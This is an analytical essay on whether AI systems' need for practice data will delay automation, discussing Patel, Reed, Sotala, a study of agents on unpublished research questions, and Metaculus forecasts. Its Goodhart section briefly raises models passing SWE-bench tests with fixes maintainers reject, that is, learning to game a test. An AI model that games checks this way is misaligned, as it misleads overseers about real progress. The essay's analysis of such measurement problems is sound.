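Several writers have tried to forecast how much longer tacit skills will delay automation by asking where AI systems will get practice. They argue that many skills come only from doing the work, so AI will take longer to master them than its test scores suggest. None of them defends the strong limit, and they disagree with more optimistic forecasters about how large the weak limit is.

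### Learning from someone else's notes

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, imagines teaching the saxophone through written notes. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which he later defined as AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.) A student tries to play, and as soon as she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student has to play from these notes. The teacher improves the notes after every failure, but no student learns to play, because people learn the saxophone by blowing, listening and adjusting.

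Patel thinks users of language models are in the teacher's position, because they can rewrite their instructions but the model does not get better from one job to the next as an employee would. He spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help with essays, and rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it to the model, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement was gone by the end of the session. A programming assistant that summarised its long sessions sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

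These experiences date from mid-2025, and the saxophone example overlooks a difference between students and models. A teacher cannot copy one student's lips and ears, so what that student learns through practice can reach the next only through notes. A programmer can copy a network's weights exactly, so if practice changed the weights, the next model could start where the first one stopped. The problem is therefore that the models did not change their weights as they worked, and a machine is not restricted to learning from text.

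Developers can change a model's weights by training it further on a particular task. Patel objects that somebody has to build practice problems for this, whereas his human editors improved by noticing small things for themselves. But the difference may be one of degree. An editor sees that a clip did well, works out why and adjusts, and reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever led to a good result. Models have needed more examples for each adjustment and have been worse at judging their own work, which makes learning slower but not impossible.

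GPT-6 Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its own notes, which suggests that written summaries lose something. But when it kept its earlier reasoning, it learned new games about as quickly as a person. The test did not measure whether a model can build up skill over months in a job.

Patel gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes, including chasing missing receipts, by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

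AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this spending is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But a company that expects to have models that learn better in five years can still make money from spreadsheet skills in the meantime, which weakens the argument.

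Patel's other example is more convincing. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that the biologist is valuable because nobody has to set up training for each such small task, many of which differ between laboratories. Suppose the training would cost $5,000 and save ten hours of work a year at $50 an hour. It would take ten years to pay for itself, so the laboratory would keep the biologist even though a machine could learn the task. Patel expected models to be able to learn on the job as well as people in another five to ten years.

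### One field at a time

David Hugh-Jones applies Polanyi's distinction to AI forecasts in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025). He thinks that neural networks can probably learn to do anything people can, but that reinforcement learning needs data from each kind of task. It is unclear whether the tacit skills of a good lawyer would help a model become a good doctor, or whether a town planner's skills would carry over from Leeds to Bristol. Since people spend years specialising, he expects AI to master fields one by one.

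However, people may specialise for a reason that does not apply to machines. A lawyer has to give up most of her legal work to train as a doctor, while a company can train one model in both law and medicine. Researchers can also measure how much a skill transfers. For example, the robot model π0.7 transferred some of its skill to new arms and new tasks, but with lower success rates.

*Limits to Learning* argues more broadly that data limit intelligence of any kind. Its example is the European explorers who starved in the Arctic because they did not know, as the Inuit did, how to build igloos or hunt the local animals. The essay treats AlphaGo Zero's unlimited supply of practice games as a special case, because no program can generate real-world data that way. It also poses a choice between an IQ of 200 and early access to all the research papers of the next 50 years. It concludes that a superintelligence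 would have to fail conspicuously before it could take over the world.

The essay's example of the Moon landings suggests an exception. The astronauts trained in simulators and the engineers had the budget to blow up rockets, but Apollo 11 landed at the first attempt, before anyone had practised the whole mission. A planner could likewise combine steps that it or somebody else had already tested. In the Arctic example, too, other people already had the knowledge, and the explorers could have learned at least some of it from them.

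### Why automated research might not be enough

Some forecasters expect that once AI systems can do AI research, they will quickly build a superintelligence that outperforms people at almost everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues against this in five steps:

1. A system has to practise most skills before it becomes good at them.
2. For most skills, AI companies do not have the data that this practice would require.
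3. Learning more from each example does not solve this, because in most cases there are no relevant data.
4. Simulations and artificial data cannot solve it either.
5. The data will therefore become available only as people use AI throughout the economy.

Programming is the main exception because programmers have posted their actual work online, whereas for most other jobs people have posted descriptions, comments and advice. Reed compares training a model on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. In his example, Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but is not a great player. He also guesses that without the internet, reaching today's level of AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

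The third step is too strong. Reed himself urges organisations to use the bargaining power that their data give them, and he believes European industry has a rich stock of data. A factory or law firm already has records of people doing the work, and the call centre's assistant learned from such records. The obstacle in these cases is the data's price or the owner's permission. Reed's claim fits the baker better, since nobody has recorded the pressure of her hands. Even there, a machine that had learned to handle other soft materials would probably need fewer examples than one that started from nothing.

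He gives two reasons for the fourth step. One is that researchers who never leave the data centre can't tell whether a new model is better at a real job or only at a test of it. In the benchmark SWE-bench, models fix faults in real software and automatic tests check the fixes. He cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that pass.

Let *p* be the share of repairs that pass the tests and *c* the share of those that the maintainers would accept. The share of useful repairs is then

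*pc*

If *c* stays at 0.5 while *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, useful repairs rise from 30% to 40%. For the models to have made no real progress, *c* would have to fall to 0.375. An imperfect test can therefore still guide research, unless the models learn to pass it in ways the maintainers dislike. The essay takes its title from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. AI companies can check whether this is happening by asking maintainers to review a sample of repairs from each new model. That takes some contact with the outside world, though much less than deploying the model in every software company.

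### Hayek and the unsold loaf

Reed's other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central office could run an economy well, because much of the knowledge it would need is local and soon out of date. A shipper, for example, makes his living by knowing which vessels are about to sail half empty. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a source of tin is lost, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin, even if they never find out why it rose.

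Most of what the shipper knows is easy to put into words. It is at most relational tacit knowledge, but there is too much of it to gather in time. Reed goes further, arguing that some of the knowledge does not exist until people make choices in a market. Hayek came closer to this view in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. A note in Reed's essay credits the basic point to an earlier economist, Ludwig von Mises.

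Suppose a bakery is thinking of selling a rye loaf with fennel. Nobody has a record of how many customers would buy it, and the customers may not know until they taste it, so neither the baker nor a planner can look up the answer. The baker can guess from how earlier loaves sold, bake thirty and count how many are left at closing time, and a planner could do the same if the owner let it run the shop.

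Hayek's argument therefore favours whoever takes part in the market, whether a person or a machine. It is a good reason to doubt that a planner in a sealed data centre would know what customers will want, but it does not show that the planner would start out worse than a newcomer to the trade, who also has to guess.

Reed expects such a system to fare as he does at the board game *Twilight Imperium*. He enjoys preparing for weeks, but within minutes of starting a twelve-hour game, the other players have ruined his plan. He says he rarely plays, though, and the comparison doesn't show how quickly a better learner would recover after the first few surprises.

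### Getting more from less practice

Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, had already replied to several of these points. Drawing on research into human experts, he divides expertise into two skills, recognising patterns and using them to simulate what might happen.

One of his cases shows how the two fit together. A fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed into a burning basement he had not known about. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but in a later interview he could explain that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. A planner could do something similar by comparing its sensor readings with its world model's predictions, without being told about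 basements.

Sotala argues that machines could simulate much more than people do. People's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. He also cites the superforecasters, the most accurate participants in a large forecasting contest. Most had no special expertise in the subjects they were asked about, and they relied on careful thinking about what could cause an event. The contest used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

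2(1 − *q*)²

where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. In the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. To get these scores by giving the same *q* every time, a forecaster would have to put about 65% and 57% on the correct answer.

The superforecasters' performance is evidence that good reasoning can partly replace experience in a field. But the contest tested only prediction, and a person who can predict whether a bakery will fail may be unable to run one. The superforecasters had also practiced forecasting, with clear results to learn from.

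Machines might also learn faster than people from the same experience. Sotala describes research on children learning musical instruments, which is close to Patel's example. Some children made far fewer mistakes the second time they played a piece, while slower learners did not seem to notice or remember their mistakes. Children who already played another instrument learned faster, perhaps because they no longer had to think about reading the notes. The saxophone students all need practice, but some need more than others.

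Some practice can come from records. Chess players improve by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it and then checking. Sotala suggests that an AI system could test its predictions about people the same way, using forums, videos and emails. He concedes that a simulation of people is only as good as the model behind it, so the system needs outside data to correct it. Records can provide some of this data, but they show only how people responded to what someone else did, so a planner trying something new still has to see how people react.

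Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could even design a very fast learner, because they would not have enough different real problems to test it on. He points out that human learning evolved in response to such problems. But people can also learn to use spreadsheets and play the saxophone, which had no role in that evolution. A method of learning can evidently work on tasks that were not used to develop it, though researchers would still need a good variety of problems to find such a method.

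### Practice shared between copies

Another reply is that an AI system can practise in many places at once. Patel accepts this and expects it to have huge effects once models can learn on the job. Billions of copies could do different jobs and merge what they learn, so one system would in effect be learning every job in the world.

How much time this saves depends on how soon the results come in. If a learner has to see the results of one round of attempts before it can plan the next, *r* rounds take at least

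*T* = *rd*

where *d* is the time until the results of a round are known. Suppose a planner has to bake 10,000 loaves and each takes four hours. With a single oven that bakes one loaf at a time, this would take more than four and a half years. A thousand ovens could finish in ten rounds, or 40 hours. But if it takes two years to find out whether a new restaurant will survive, ten rounds take 20 years, however many restaurants the company opens. Early signs such as bookings would shorten this, if they were reliable enough.

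Extra copies also become less useful. Patel expects each of the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a lot from their work and the next 1,000 to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. Whether it would depends on how common the unfamiliar problems are. If a problem comes up once in every 100,000 jobs, a system has about a 1% chance of encountering it in 1,000 jobs but will encounter it about ten times in a million. Sharing what each copy learns also does little for knowledge that matters in only one place, such as how a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

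Companies can get this practice by selling their systems to people who use them for real work. Reed agrees, and adds that an AI company could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this would take a lot of time and money, and the tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations used to train Physical Intelligence's robots suggest the same. He also says that superintelligence is possible. He is therefore arguing for a weak limit, which implies that progress will depend on how quickly AI spreads through the economy.

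### AI research as a test case

AI research is a useful test of these arguments because AI companies have plenty of practice data for it. Their own staff do the work, and much of it is code. If machines still struggle with part of the work, a general shortage of data does not explain why.

Choosing what to investigate is a likely candidate. A researcher has to sense which question will lead somewhere before anyone knows the answer, an ability Polanyi called foreknowledge. Experiments on a small model may give results within hours, but it can take years to find out whether a question was worth asking. By the formula above, a learner would get very few rounds of practice at choosing questions. It could instead train on past papers and try to predict which turned out to matter.

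In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on a computer, the central questions of two papers. Researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet published them. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors, who were outside the study team, then graded the results.

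The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

The study tests whether agents can decide what evidence would answer an open question and recognise when an answer is good enough. It does not test the earlier part of the craft, choosing the questions, because the agents did not have to do that. If agents fail at the later part, they probably can't yet be trusted to choose questions either.

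Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Agents that could answer 26% of such questions well enough would still fail on both papers about 55% of the time (0.74 × 0.74). The authors may also have preferred their own approach, and nobody gave the same six days to human researchers who were new to the question.

The two findings are compatible. A company's research includes many tasks with a clear goal, such as making a program run faster, and Claude could lead a quarter of the work by leading many of these. Neither finding shows that the missing judgement is tacit. To test that, Kirgis and colleagues could give the agents a written guide to how the original authors make such decisions and see whether their results improve.

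Reed accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that AI systems will soon automate AI research, but denies that other abilities would quickly follow. If research judgement also takes long practice, even automating AI research will take longer.

### Two dates from Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and track their accuracy. In July 2026, it listed median forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" AI system. Only the second question includes a physical task, but the gap of just over four years isn't necessarily the forecasters' estimate of how long manual skill will hold machines back.

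| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, at the level of the silver Loebner Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, using text, images and sound |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns; better than 75% of students at SAT maths, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data | At least 75% in each subject of a 57-subject test and 90% on average; 90% on a set of programming problems |
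| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed scale model of a racing car from instructions |

The other requirements differ too, so some of the gap could come from the longer Turing test. Each date also depends on someone running the tests. The rule about SAT papers could delay the earlier date for any model trained on most of the internet, however good it is at maths.

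The difference between two medians can also mislead. Suppose three forecasters give 2027, 2028 and 2035 for the easier goal and, in the same order, 2030, 2040 and 2036 for the harder one. The medians, 2028 and 2036, are eight years apart, but the forecasters' individual gaps are 3, 12 and 1 years, so the median gap is three years. On Metaculus, about 1,800 people answered one question and about 1,900 answered the other, and they may not be the same people.

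Finally, the model car is a limited test of craft. The kit comes with printed instructions, and its designers made the parts to fit together. Assembling it takes steady, sensitive fingers, so it tests somatic tacit knowledge, but the builder doesn't have to decide what would make a good car. One successful demonstration meets the requirement. A machine could pass and still be unable to tell when dough is ready.

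### What to watch for

If practice matters as much as Reed believes, AI systems will become excellent at AI research while staying mediocre at jobs for which nobody has collected data. Their skill in each field should improve mainly after companies start using them there. Scores on automatic tests should rise faster than the share of work that customers accept.

The opposite results would favour Sotala's view, for example if a system did well in a field absent from its training after no more practice than a new employee gets. Repeating the study of unpublished papers would also help, especially with more papers and a comparison group of human researchers. If authors began to accept most of the agents' answers, that would suggest research judgement is easier to acquire than it looked in July 2026.

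The most direct evidence would come from putting each new generation of models in charge of the same bakery equipment and counting the loaves it spoils before a master baker accepts one as her own. If the number stayed near ten thousand, the forecasts of slow progress would look sound. If it fell to a hundred, practice would still be necessary but no longer much of an obstacle. Researchers would have to make sure that the newer models had not already trained on records of baking, which is difficult to check when training data are so large and varied.
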